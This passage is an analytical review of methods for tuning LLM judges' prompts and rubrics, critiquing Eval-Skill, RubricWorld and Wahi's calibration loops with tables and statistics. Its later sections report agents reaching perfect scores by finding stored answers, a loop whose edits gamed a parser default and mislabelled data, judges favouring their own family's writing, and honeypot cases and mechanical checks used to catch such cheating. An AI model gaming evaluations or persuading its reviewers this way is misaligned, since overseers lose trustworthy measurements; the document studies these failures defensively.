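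| Judge | No skill | Naive skill | Eval-Skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.80% | 62.31% | 67.55% | 11.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.04% | 62.92% | 70.48% | 13.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.27% | 84.91% | 86.78% | 18.51 |

The claimed gain of more than 10 points therefore holds on this benchmark. On the older RewardBench, which has two answers per question, Yue and colleagues report a gain of more than 5 points, but their table shows 5.1, 4.6 and 4.1 for the same three judges. On a third benchmark, RM-Bench, the gains were between 5 and 9 points.

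The search accounts for only part of the improvement. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the naive skill alone produced 16.6 of the 18.5 points gained. The search added more for the Qwen judges, with gains of 5.2 and 7.6 points beyond the naive skill.

The safety domain contributes about a third of each judge's average gain. Qwen3 8B went from 69.6% to 93.3% there, and the naive skill had already brought it to 90.7%. In this domain the better answer is generally the one that refuses a harmful request. A judge that had been rewarding helpful detail can learn this from a single sentence. This is useful if the developer wants refusals, but it does not make the judge much better at telling good answers from bad ones in general. The domain average also counts precise instruction following as much as any other domain, although it had only about 60 test questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 31 points on those,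 and its accuracy of 76% has a margin of error of roughly 11 points.

Simple methods do well on the same benchmark. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) wrote one sentence per domain, such as an instruction to focus on whether the mathematical reasoning is valid, and finalized the sentences before collecting any data. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as judge, this raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%. Averaging eight scores per answer instead raised it to 81.5%, at five times the cost, and combining the two methods raised it to 83.6%. These results are not directly comparable with those of Yue and colleagues, because Lail and Markham's judge scored each answer separately and they counted every tie as an error. Averaging therefore helped partly by breaking ties, which fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. A search should still beat both fixed sentences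 and averaging, but Yue and colleagues did not include averaging among their baselines.

Lail and Markham also tried showing the judge an answer to another question, along with its score, as a reference point for the scale. This added 1 to 2 points when they used a single score and almost nothing when they averaged eight.

### Skills from one judge used by another

A skill depends partly on the behaviour of the judge that answered the cases. If edits were specific to a model family, a skill built from a Qwen judge's behaviour would help other Qwen judges more than a DeepSeek judge. Yue and colleagues exchanged skills among four judges. The table shows accuracies on RewardBench 2, where each row is a judge and each column after the first two is the model whose behaviour the skill came from.

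| Judge | No skill | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3.6 35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.80% | 67.55% | 68.24% | 61.04% | 63.07% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.04% | 72.17% | 70.48% | 62.25% | 69.46% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 77.24% | 86.64% | 86.07% | 85.37% | 87.09% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.27% | 84.51% | 87.06% | 81.59% | 86.78% |

Every skill helped every judge, and no judge did best with the skill from its own behaviour. The DeepSeek judge did slightly better with the skill from Qwen3 8B than with its own. The two small Qwen judges gained least from the large Qwen model's skill, less than from DeepSeek's. This suggests that a judge's ability matters more than its family. A large model makes fewer errors, and a skill that corrects them may leave out what a small model needs, or may be too complicated for it to follow. (On the older RewardBench, the DeepSeek skill lowered Qwen3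 4B's accuracy by 1.7 points.)

A mismatch between domains reduced accuracy far more than a mismatch between model families. When Qwen3 8B judged factuality with the skill for focus, which is about staying on the question, its accuracy was about 11 points (21%) lower than with no skill. With the factuality skill, it gained 12 points. A skill seems to contain mainly the priorities reflected in a particular set of labels, which any capable judge can apply.

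This is evidence against the idea that useful edits have to suit the quirks of one model family, but it doesn't test a change of proposer, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote all the skills. Its own answers to the cases also shaped the drafts for every judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest gain of the main judges, as we would expect if a proposer understood its own family best. But Google's Gemma 4 E4B gained 16.6 points and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gained 13.2, so any advantage for a related judge is probably small. Yue and colleagues do not break the results down by which model wrote the answers, so we can't tell whether the skills made judges more favourable to DeepSeek's answers.

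In another experiment, a judge chose the best of eight answers, once with a skill and once without, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro decided which choice was better. The choices made with a skill generally won more often. But a DeepSeek model had also written the skill, so a preference shared by the two models could account for some of those wins. The benchmark results do not have this problem, because the benchmark's labels were fixed in advance.

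A proposer from a different model family than the judge can also produce large gains. Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, used OpenAI's o3 to edit the prompts of image judges from Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL families, with human labels. In their preliminary tests, o3's edits became less effective as it received more images at once. Their system therefore turns the images into text, and it searches for both a better judge prompt and a captioning prompt that brings out the details the judge needs. On a set of safe and unsafe images, accuracy rose from 67% to 82% for the Qwen judge and from 65% to 84% for Llama 4 Scout. Pan and colleagues did not try a proposer from either judge's family, so their results don't show whether a related one would do better or worse.

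### RubricWorld: predicting what an edit will break

GEPA and Eval-Skill score a candidate by how often the judge is right. Very different edits can produce the same net gain, such as raising the number of essays a judge scores correctly from 120 to 128 out of 200.

| Edit | Corrected | Newly broken | Net gain | Share of errors corrected | Share of correct scores broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
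| X | 10 | 2 | 8 | 12.5% | 1.7% |
| Y | 50 | 42 | 8 | 62.5% | 35.0% |

If an edit had no real effect, it would be as likely to break a score as to correct one. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would then occur about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 50 to 42 almost half the time. The evidence for X is therefore much stronger, although the net gain is the same. The counts also help the proposer decide what to do with each edit. Y's rule fixes most of the errors but applies too widely, so it may be worth narrowing, while X is safe to keep but leaves most of the errors in place.

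RubricWorld, a method by Pu and colleagues, keeps these counts for each boundary between adjacent scores. A scale from 1 to 6 has five boundaries, and an essay scored 4 lies above the first three. At each boundary, the correction rate is the share of wrong decisions that an edit corrects, and the degradation rate is the share of correct decisions that it makes wrong.

A round starts with the largest group of similar errors, for example essays that the judge scores 4 or higher and people score 3 or lower. The proposer writes five edits aimed at that boundary. Testing all five would take many calls to the judge, so a small trained model, called the world model, predicts their effects:

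predicted rates = σ(W·a + c + U[(A·a) ⊙ (B·h)]).

Here a is a numerical representation of the edit and its target, and h represents the current rubric, the effects of earlier edits and the judge's present errors. The matrices W, A, B and U and the vector c are learned from edits with measured effects. W·a represents the typical effect of an edit like this under any rubric. The term in square brackets multiplies the two representations element by element (⊙), so the prediction can depend on the rubric. The function σ keeps each rate between 0 and 1.

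Pu and colleagues give an example of how an edit's effect can depend on the rubric it is applied to. After edit A, edit C corrects the grading of 41 essays and makes it wrong for 10, but after edit B it corrects 7 and makes 23 wrong. They present this as an illustration and do not claim to know how common such reversals are.

The system scores each edit with five copies of the predictor, trained from different random starting points, and lowers the edit's score where they disagree. It picks the edit with the highest predicted correction rate among those with low predicted degradation at every boundary. It then tests only that edit on the judge, using a set of labelled training essays (400 in the main runs). The measured effect becomes new training data for the predictor even if the system later rejects the edit.

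The system accepts the edit only if it passes a test on essays the system has not yet used. The test must show with high confidence that the edit corrects at least 80% of the errors at its target boundary and breaks no more than 8% of the correct decisions at any protected boundary. With three protected boundaries and an error allowance of 5%, the smallest sample that can pass has 20 errors at the target, all corrected, and 53 correct decisions at each protected boundary, none broken.

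That rule is hard to reconcile with the results. The edits the system selected corrected 16.2% of the target errors on average, so few can have come near 80%, yet the rubrics improved a great deal in five rounds. Perhaps a few edits corrected nearly everything at their boundary while the others did almost nothing. Pu and colleagues do not report how many edits passed, a figure that would resolve the question.

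The world model's predictions were imprecise but still useful for choosing edits. On unseen rubrics, its predicted correction rates were off by 24.6 percentage points on average, compared with 39.1 for a version given only the edit. Edits chosen with the edit-only version corrected 8.5% of the target errors but turned 8.8% of the correct decisions into errors, compared with only 2.5% for edits chosen with the full model.

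Accuracy after five rounds averaged 27.3% over the three judges when the system measured the candidates' effects directly, against 40.2% when it predicted them with the world model. This is puzzling, because measured effects ought to be at least as informative as predicted ones. Choosing the best of several noisy measurements favours edits that scored well by chance, which may explain part of the gap, but Pu and colleagues do not examine this.

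Under the strict acceptance rule, 3.2% of correct decisions on the test essays became incorrect, compared with 7.8% under a rule that used the observed rates without a margin for error. Final agreement with people was almost the same under both rules. More rounds brought no clear benefit. In runs of 100 rounds with gpt-5-mini, validation accuracy stayed near 41%.

### How much of the gain is a corrected scale

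Pu and colleagues tested RubricWorld with Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's QwQ 32B and gpt-5-mini as judges. People wrote and scored all the answers, so self-preference could not affect the results. Pu and colleagues do not name the proposer, so we cannot tell whether it mattered if the proposer and judge came from the same model family. The table gives accuracy on the test sets with the original and the edited rubric. I calculated the last row from the published score counts, and it gives the accuracy of a judge that always chooses the most common score.

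| Judge | Teachers' answers (EIR) | Essays (ASAP 2.0) | Short answers (ASAP-SAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.4% → 64.9% | 12.5% → 34.9% | 2.0% → 29.5% |
| QwQ 32B | 68.2% → 73.9% | 22.2% → 38.9% | 14.2% → 34.1% |
| gpt-5-mini | 73.4% → 81.2% | 18.2% → 46.7% | 7.8% → 39.2% |
| Always the commonest score | not available | 36.7% | 31.5% |

The rise from 18.20% to 46.70% for gpt-5-mini on the essays is correct as reported, and the best rival method, an earlier prompt optimiser called APO, reached only 24.10%. But the starting point is low. A judge that picked one of the six scores at random would be right 16.7% of the time, and one that gave every essay a 3 would be right 36.7% of the time. The edited judge therefore gained 28.5 points but is only 10 points better than a judge that always gives a 3. QwQ 32B is 2 points better than that baseline, and Llama 3.1 8B is slightly worse.

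On the short answers, Llama was initially right only 2% of the time, while random guessing on the four-point scale would be right 25% of the time. A judge that does this badly must be making a systematic error, such as scoring everything too high or using a different scale. One sentence about the scale could fix such an error without making the judge better at telling good answers from bad ones.

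Pu and colleagues also report quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large misses more heavily. For gpt-5-mini on the essays it rose from 0.14 to 0.45. A constant judge scores 0 on this measure, so the edited judge has learned more than the commonest score. However, a corrected scale raises this measure too. If the judge's scores are as spread out as the human ones, with variance σ², correlate with them at ρ and are too high or too low by d points on average, then

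κ = 2ρσ² / (2σ² + d²).

The human scores on the test essays have a variance of about 1.11. A judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.45 with the human scores but were two points too high on average would have a kappa of 0.16. Subtracting two points from every score would raise kappa to 0.45 without changing the order of the essays. These figures are close to the reported ones, but a uniform error cannot be the whole explanation, because such a judge would probably match fewer than 18% of the human scores exactly.

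A simple test is to find which human score most often goes with each of the original judge's scores on the training essays, and then convert the judge's test scores to those human scores. Converted scores close to 46.7% would mean that the edits mainly corrected the scale, whereas a result well short of that would mean that they gave the judge useful information about essays. Comparing the rank correlation before and after the edits would also help.

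On the teachers' answers, where the judges started with a workable scale, the gains were between 5.7 and 9.5 points. I think this range is the better guide to what a search adds to a rubric that already works reasonably well. Two older methods beat RubricWorld on these answers in some cases. APO reached 75.3% with QwQ 32B, and GradeOpt, which derives grading guidelines from misgraded answers, reached 82.9% with gpt-5-mini. The test set has only 139 answers, so those leads are two or three answers each.

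Correcting a scale can still be worthwhile, because a developer who needs scores to match human ones has to get the level right. The default of 2 that Opus wrote for verbosity is mostly this kind of correction.

### Where better instructions gain little

Gains tend to be large where the original instructions left out something simple, and are often small elsewhere. Yue and colleagues tested skills on pairs of medical answers from HealthBench, all written by Qwen3 8B. The Qwen3 8B judge improved from 53.5% to 54.3%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3.6 35B gained 1.2 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 5.4. Yue and colleagues attribute the limited gains to the medical knowledge required and the similarity of the answers. For example, a judge following a workflow that includes a dosage check still needs to know the correct dosage.

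They also built a single skill for JudgeBench, which mixes general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It helped the stronger judges but not Qwen3 4B or 8B, which had trouble following its many branches. With repeated refinement of one skill, accuracy soon plateaued and then fluctuated, partly because the later versions overfitted the 100 cases.

Results for the image judges were similarly uneven. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout went from 75% to 77% on a test of whether a picture matches its caption, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. When rating the naturalness of images on a seven-point scale, the Qwen judge rose from 8% to 14%, roughly what random guessing would achieve.

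There may also be a limit to what any written instructions can do. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 2.8 million texts with records of which ones people preferred, such as accepted papers, merged code and upvoted stories. They used four methods to find criteria that predict these choices, and optimised the prompts a model uses to score each text on each criterion. They then trained one model to predict the choices from the scores alone, and another to predict them from both the scores and the text.

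The model that read the text predicted better in every domain. Written criteria capture an estimated 85% or more of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. A gap remained even after adding the estimated contribution of criteria that had not been found.

This is indirect evidence about the systems above, because Spangher and colleagues optimised their prompts for consistent scoring, not for agreement with human labels. They also do not claim that the gap consists of knowledge people cannot put into words, only that several other explanations failed. If the gap is real, a proposer that has already found the main criteria will have little to add in fields such as fiction or peer review. Training a judge directly on the labels, or leaving the decision to people, may then help more than another round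 of edits.

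## A code-quality judge whose score improved when its rubric was deleted

In Wahi's field report, a judge reads a directory of source code and rates it from 1 to 5, overall and on four qualities such as robustness. In an early version of the calibration loop, the proposer replaced the judge's whole rubric with a short placeholder in square brackets. The judge then wrote ordinary prose without any of the score fields that the surrounding software expected. The code that extracts scores from the judge's reply silently put a 3 in each missing field. This lowered the mean absolute error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the acceptance rule kept the edit. The mistake was discovered only when a person checked the result.

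Each part of the loop had worked as designed, but the parser's default had unintentionally become part of the measurement. An edit in the loop for document-review prompts caused the opposite error. It changed the requested output from a single object to a list. The agent returned correct findings as a list, but the scoring script could not read a list and crashed. Such a crash can bring the pass rate to zero, and the loop then discards a good edit.

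### Why a constant 3 had a lower error

On a five-point scale, a score of 3 can be wrong by at most two points, while a 4 can be wrong by three and a 5 by four. The original judge scored too high, giving many 4s and 5s. The table shows how the absolute error on one directory changes when a 3 replaces the judge's score.

| Judge's score | Label is 1, 2 or 3 | Label is 4 | Label is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
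| 4 | falls by 1 | rises by 1 | rises by 1 |
| 5 | falls by 2 | no change | rises by 2 |

Suppose the judge gave 20 directories a 4, and people gave nine of them a 4, six a 3 and five a 2. The judge's errors add up to 16 points. Giving every directory a 3 would reduce the total to 14, even though it would match people's scores only six times and the judge matches them nine times. Among directories that the judge scored 4, a constant 3 has the lower total error whenever people gave more than half of them a 3 or less. The constant gains most where the judge gave a 5 and people gave a 3 or less, so a more generous judge is easier to beat.

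The constant was still off by almost a full point on average, and its lead was small. If the error was averaged over 54 scores, a drop of 0.04 is about two points in total.

Comparing the judge with one that always gives the same score would have exposed the problem. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, makes this comparison for its own judges. It estimates how likely a scorer is to represent the experts' scores at least as well as one of the experts does. The best constant judges, always 3 and always 4, reached about 0.51, well below the model judges. The parser needs a separate safeguard, and the simplest is to count an unreadable reply as an error. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, counts invalid replies as wrong, so a judge that stops giving verdicts can only lose accuracy.

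### Six rounds of edits

Wahi also reports six rounds of calibration on 54 code directories. The starting judge had a mean absolute error of 0.67 and was better than the one in the deleted-rubric case. The table includes the whole numbers of directories and points that correspond to the published percentages and errors.

| Round | Edit | Exact matches out of 54 | Exact match | Mean absolute error | Total error in points |
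|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 | 46.30% | 0.67 | 36 |
| 2 | Stricter score definitions | 24 | 44.44% | 0.69 | 37 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 46.30% | 0.69 | 37 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 44.44% | 0.65 | 35 |
| 5 | Score caps for subscription leaks in frontend code | 23 | 42.59% | 0.72 | 39 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 | 51.85% | 0.57 | 31 |

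The edits in rounds 2 to 5 targeted the judge's overly high scores. One backend service kept allocating memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge gave it a 4 for robustness, while a human expert gave it a 1. An interface component that never closed its event subscriptions got a 4 from the judge and a 2 from the expert. Code in a third directory contained production passwords and discarded every error without reporting it, but the judge gave it a 4 and praised the error handling as defensive. The judge had identified the relevant code and misjudged it, so telling it to read more carefully would not have helped.

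None of these four edits raised exact matches above the starting 25. Round 6 kept the rubric's wording but made the judge write its rationale before its score, and exact matches rose to 28. Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore advice in a rubric but not the order of its output, and suggests preferring edits that remove a choice from the judge.

That conclusion is stronger than the four edits support. A cap for memory leaks affects only directories that have them, so if two of the 54 did, a perfect rule could add at most two matches. And if people gave a directory a 1, a cap that lowers the judge's score from 4 to 2 removes two points of error without adding a match. Exact match over the whole set is therefore a poor test of such a rule. Yue and colleagues gained more than 10 points by changing only what the instructions said, though they searched over many candidates and their benchmark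 rewarded some very simple rules.

The position of a rule in the prompt may matter too. In one of the document-review tasks, four cases timed out because the agent kept trying to use tools it did not have. An instruction not to use them, added below a command to read a file, fixed two of the cases. Nearly the same instruction fixed all four when it was placed above the command and marked as overriding it. Four cases are weak evidence, but a sensible rubric edit could fail in the same way if it contradicts an earlier line.

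### How much weight five directories can bear

Wahi attributes a rise from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five directories, to the change in output order. The figures come from rounds 5 and 6, which used the same rubric, so comparing them isolates the effect of the order. But round 5 was also the worst of the six rounds, and the gain over the unedited judge is three directories.

Rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by at most one case, so a change of three to five is probably more than noise between runs. It is much less certain that other code would show the same gain. In the most favourable case, the judge gained five matches and lost none, but a split that one-sided would occur about 6% of the time even if the order made no difference. If the judge gained three and lost none, the figure is 25%. Any directories that went from right to wrong would weaken the evidence further.

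The total error is somewhat better evidence, since it fell by eight points between rounds 5 and 6, but the published totals don't show how many directories moved in each direction. If eight directories each moved a point closer to their labels and none moved away, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. If 14 moved a point closer and six moved a point away, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

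Exact match also counts agreement by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that exact match exceeded Cohen's kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points on one benchmark. Wahi reports no kappa. But if the labels were the same as in the deleted-rubric case, the constant score of 3, which had an error of 0.92, is an accidental baseline, and the judge beat it comfortably in all six rounds.

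### Rationale first or score first

A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what it has already written. If the score comes first, the model chooses it before writing any analysis, and the explanation that follows tends to justify it. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had GPT-4 rate how serious the problems were in 25 sets of dialogues, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 5.34 with the reasons first and 3.26 with the score first, although the reasons were similar. With a later version of GPT-4, the averages were nearly the same, at 7.54 and 7.69. They did not compare the scores with human ones, so the experiment shows that order can change a score but not which order is better.

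Mahmud tested this against simulator-confirmed labels. Twelve models judged whether each of 228 hardware modules, half of them faulty, met its specification. For three of them, Mahmud varied the output order separately from an instruction to trace the logic step by step. The table gives their accuracy.

| Model | Verdict first | Verdict first, with tracing | Reason first | Reason first, with tracing |
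|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.7% | 67.1% | 77.6% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 71.9% | 68.9% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.9% | 80.7% | 85.1% | 90.4% |

Putting the reason before the verdict, with no other change, raised the score by 7.9 points on average. The tracing instruction alone lowered it by 1.3 points, but the two together raised it by 13.2. In 15 replies from the verdict-first runs, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite one in its explanation. All 15 verdicts were correct when the reason came first.

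These results suggest another explanation for the code-quality rounds. In round 4, Wahi added step-by-step verification while the score still came first, the combination that did not help in Mahmud's experiment. If the verification steps were still in the prompt in round 6, they may have started to help only then, and the new order would explain only part of the improvement.

Mahmud picked these three models because they had gained the most from both changes together. The other nine changed by between −1.3 and 4.8 points, none of them statistically significant. Models that already reasoned at length before answering had little to gain. The order also changed which errors the judges made. With the reason first and no tracing instruction, GPT-4.1 rejected 33% of the correct modules instead of 59%, but accepted 10.5% of the faulty ones instead of 1.8%. A team that mainly wants to avoid missing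 faults might prefer the less accurate judge.

Other studies found that the opposite order, with the verdict before the critique, works better. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, this order produced the most accurate judgments in five of eight settings, and models trained on the scores of such judges did best in 12 of 16. One suggested explanation is that a weak judge writes a mistaken critique and then follows it. The reference labels in that study came from a majority vote of three models, which makes the accuracy figures less convincing. But *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) also reports that an OLMo 2 judge agreed more closely with human annotations when it gave its score first, and doing so took about 10 tokens per verdict instead of 150.

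Output order therefore seems worth testing for each judge, since neither order seems to be a safe default. The test takes little work because there are only two orders to try, and the better scorer on a small held-out set is less likely to have won by luck when there are two candidates than when there are fifty.

### From 80% on the tuning subset to 52% overall

Wahi tuned the judge on a small subset of the directories, where it reached 80% exact match. With the same prompt, it reached 51.9% on all 54. The report gives the subset's size as 15 in one place and 10 in another, so the judge matched either 12 of 15 or 8 of 10.

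The drop is probably larger than these figures show, because the full set appears to include the subset. If the judge gave the same scores both times, it matched 16 of the 39 directories outside the subset (41%) or 20 of 44 (45%). The unedited judge matched 46% of the full set. Its result on those directories alone is not available, but there is no evidence here that the tuning helped much beyond the subset.

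Some of the gap may be luck, since 12 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 96%. Some may come from the labels, because senior engineers labelled 15 directories and a model labelled the other 39. Wahi describes the 80% as agreement with human labels, so the tuning subset may well be the 15 that the engineers scored. If so, every directory added in the full set was labelled by the model, and the judge could have been tuned fairly well to the engineers' standards and still disagreed with the model's labels.

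The labelling model's scores differed from the engineers' by up to 0.3 points on average. Because scores are whole numbers, up to 30% of its labels could be wrong by a point on the directories used for tuning. Its error may be higher on new directories, for the same reason that the judge's was. Separate results for the 15 and the 39 would show how much of the drop is due to overfitting and how much to differences between labellers, but Wahi gives only the combined figure.

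### Separated roles and mechanical checks

The safeguards Wahi describes belong mainly to the other loop, which edits the prompts of document-review agents. That loop splits the proposer's work between two models. The Critic reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not suggest wording. The Optimizer drafts an edit from that diagnosis and never runs a test. This split makes it harder for a model to invent a diagnosis to justify an edit it has already chosen. The Teacher then reviews the edit's text. Only a fourth component, the Orchestrator, can run evaluations, open files or apply an edit.

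Before the Teacher reads an edit, the Orchestrator runs four mechanical checks. It rejects an edit that:

- adds more than one example;
- changes more than two instructions, or five if the Critic has called for a restructuring;
- tells the agent to read files, search or run commands;
- leaves a prompt that the software can no longer read, or changes the required output format.

The Teacher cannot overrule a mechanical rejection, and its approval only allows an edit to go on to the rerun. The mechanical checks take priority because the Teacher is a language model and could be persuaded by text that another model wrote to win its approval, while persuasive text does not affect a count of examples.

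The checks catch only the problems their author thought of. The fourth might have caught the rubric's deletion if the placeholder had also removed the output format. If the format had survived, the judge could have returned well-formed scores without using any criteria, and the edit would have passed. In a later paper, Wahi makes the general point that passing a parser check is weak evidence that the content is correct. An edit that adds keywords that a judge rewards to an agent's explanations would also pass all four checks.

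Over about 50 iterations, Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Edit added too many examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed a case that no honest agent could pass | 1 |

Wahi counts all of these as bad edits stopped, though a mechanical check clearly had good reason to stop only three of them. The placeholder entry is the deleted-rubric case, and elsewhere the report says that the gate accepted that edit and a person caught it. The two edits with too many examples followed the Optimizer's instructions, which allowed three examples while the check allowed one.

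The six falls in pass rate are stronger evidence, though they support the rerun more than the mechanical checks, because all six edits had passed those checks and the Teacher had approved them. One edit lowered a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, which on the smallest suite would be a fall from eight of nine cases to three. The Teacher could not have predicted this from the text alone.

### The frozen held-out split

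The loop also chooses a held-out set before the first edit and never changes it. The models that diagnose, draft and review edits see none of its cases, and the Orchestrator sees only the overall pass rate. Seven of the ten suites have no held-out set because they have fewer than 20 cases.

The best result comes from a suite of 100 contract cases, with 81 used in the loop and 19 held out. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the loop cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalisation, and thinks such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the gains amount to nine more passes out of 81 and two more out of 19. Two extra passes are consistent with a real improvement, but the count usually varies by one between runs.

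Wahi calls the judge-calibration loop simpler and reports results from its six rounds on all 54 directories, including those used for tuning. The 51.85% is therefore not a held-out result, though most of the directories may have been new to the proposer.

### Cases that nobody should pass

One contract case was accidentally impossible because its reference answer required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. The case became useful when some early agents got perfect scores by finding stored answers, since an honest agent would have failed it. Wahi now includes such cases on purpose, and a perfect score triggers an investigation.

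In the later paper, Wahi is more cautious about what a pass means. A pass could also result from coincidence, an ambiguous case or a fault in the evaluator, and an agent that cheats selectively could fail the planted case and go unnoticed. The planted cases should stay out of the main score, since they reward a wrong answer.

The method is harder to apply to a judge that gives scores. The equivalent would be a directory with a deliberately wrong label, but on a five-point scale a judge can match any label by luck. A judge that always gives a 3 would match every planted 3. Planting several items with different wrong labels would help, as long as the proposer never sees them, because it may otherwise write rules to fit them.

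Something similar happened by accident with the contract labels. The software that imported the human reviews marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular string was missing, even if the reviewer had written the opposite. When an agent correctly reported that an agreement lacked required tax clauses, the evaluation counted this as a false alarm. The loop then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at the job. As with the deleted rubric, the cause was a default that filled in missing data with a plausible value.

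### One model family in every role

Wahi's study used a single unnamed model family, in two tiers of capability, for every role. Wahi does not say whether the model that wrote the 39 code-quality labels belonged to that family.

The rubric could have been deleted without any of this, since a proposer from another company could have written the same placeholder and the numerical rule would have accepted it. The judge's generosity is harder to interpret. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten models as judges and found that the choice of model caused more variation than the prompt or the rating scale. When the judges classified answers as correct or incorrect, the share of their mistakes that were too lenient differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. A judge from another family might not have praised the discarded errors,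 and might have responded better to the edits in rounds 2 to 5.

The model-written labels also allow another explanation of round 6. If the labelling model wrote its reasons before its scores, the new output order made the judge work more like the labeller. Agreement could then rise without the judge agreeing any more with the engineers, and the effect could be larger if the two models were related. Results on the 15 human-labelled directories alone would be a small but useful check.

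The study tested only one proposer, so it cannot show whether a proposer from the judge's own family writes better or worse edits. It also did not measure self-preference, and a related Teacher may still have been too lenient. When Mahmud had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 check explanations by the twelve reviewers, both rated their own family's more favourably, Sonnet by up to 9 points. Mahmud therefore used a third company's model to settle disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models had marked as false.

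Trying an outside model in Wahi's loop would have cost very little. In the run with 100 contract cases, diagnosing failures, drafting the edit and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while the evaluations took about 45 million. A developer could repeat those three steps with models from several companies for well under 1% of the cost of the run, although testing each extra edit would require another evaluation.

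Wahi acknowledges most of these limits, including the single model family and the model-written labels. The pass rates come from single runs, most suites have fewer than 20 cases, and all the work is either document review or code assessment. The failures are those that Wahi happened to notice, so their number doesn't measure how common each kind is. The systems are internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the figures. Wahi would most value a repeat of the output-order test with other model families. Mahmud's experiment partly provides this, since it used models from both OpenAI and Google, and at least one of these developers must differ from Wahi's unnamed one. But it tested right-or-wrong verdicts on hardware code instead of quality scores.

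## An outside model edits a judge that prefers its own writing

Wahi used one model family in every role, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used two. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the texts, generated the rubrics and judged the results, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, proposed the edits. At first Muse scored its own writing far above that of human experts. After a few rounds of Kimi's edits, it scored the human writing higher.

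### The task and the loop

The writer model receives a scientific paper with one section missing (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion) and must write that section at its original length. The paper's original section serves as the expert text. Before editing anything, Li and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol as writers and judges. When simply asked which section was better, the judges preferred the model's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing. When they used an ordinary model-written rubric, the model's section always scored higher.

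Kimi did not edit a finished rubric. It edited the instructions from which Muse wrote a new rubric for each missing section, with four to six weighted criteria. Muse then gave both versions of the section a score sᵢ from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and a program combined the scores using the weights wᵢ:

score = (Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ) × length factor.

The length factor is 1 for a text between 88% and 115% of the target length and drops quickly to 0 outside that range. The target is the length of the human section, so only the model can lose points for length.

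Kimi was instructed to widen the gap (the human score minus the model's score, averaged over the sections) "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". The data came from 13 papers with four sections each, for a total of 52 examples. Eight papers (32 examples) were for training and five (20) were for validation.

The loop ran for seven iterations. In each one, Kimi saw the current instructions, the average scores, and a short entry for every training example. Each entry listed both scores, the names and weights of the criteria, and Muse's one-line reason for each score. Kimi did not see the texts or anything from the validation papers. Li and colleagues kept the best version of the whole run. The version they print, from iteration 5, has the largest validation gap. If they chose it for that reason, the validation papers are not a true held-out set and the gap is probably a little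 too large.

### Three quarters of the change came from lower marks for the model

| Average score on validation | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human section | 3.4 | 5.0 | +1.6 |
| Muse's section | 7.6 | 2.7 | −4.9 |
| Gap | −4.2 | +2.3 | +6.5 |

The fall in Muse's marks accounts for 4.9 of the 6.5 points, or about 75%. Li and colleagues give the peak gap as 2.76, but the table has 2.3, and rounding cannot explain the difference. The two final averages may come from a later iteration than the peak. If one of them also holds at the peak, the share due to Muse's marks is between 70% and 77%.

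The expert sections ended up only in the middle of the scale, and the edited instructions define a 5 for conciseness as readable but padded. So the edit led Muse to rate its own writing as bad rather than to rate the human writing as excellent.

The edited rules show how this happened. The original instructions asked Muse to name the claims, methods and results that a strong section must convey. This produced a checklist, and a section that crammed in the whole paper scored well on it. Kimi's version gives the most weight, 35% to 40%, to leaving out whatever belongs in another section. One minor lapse caps that criterion at 5, and a criterion for good selection, worth another 25% to 30%, penalises the same lapse again. Suppose the weights are 0.40 and 0.30 and an otherwise perfect section gets a 5 on both. It scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5, so one stray detail lowers its score by 3.5 points.

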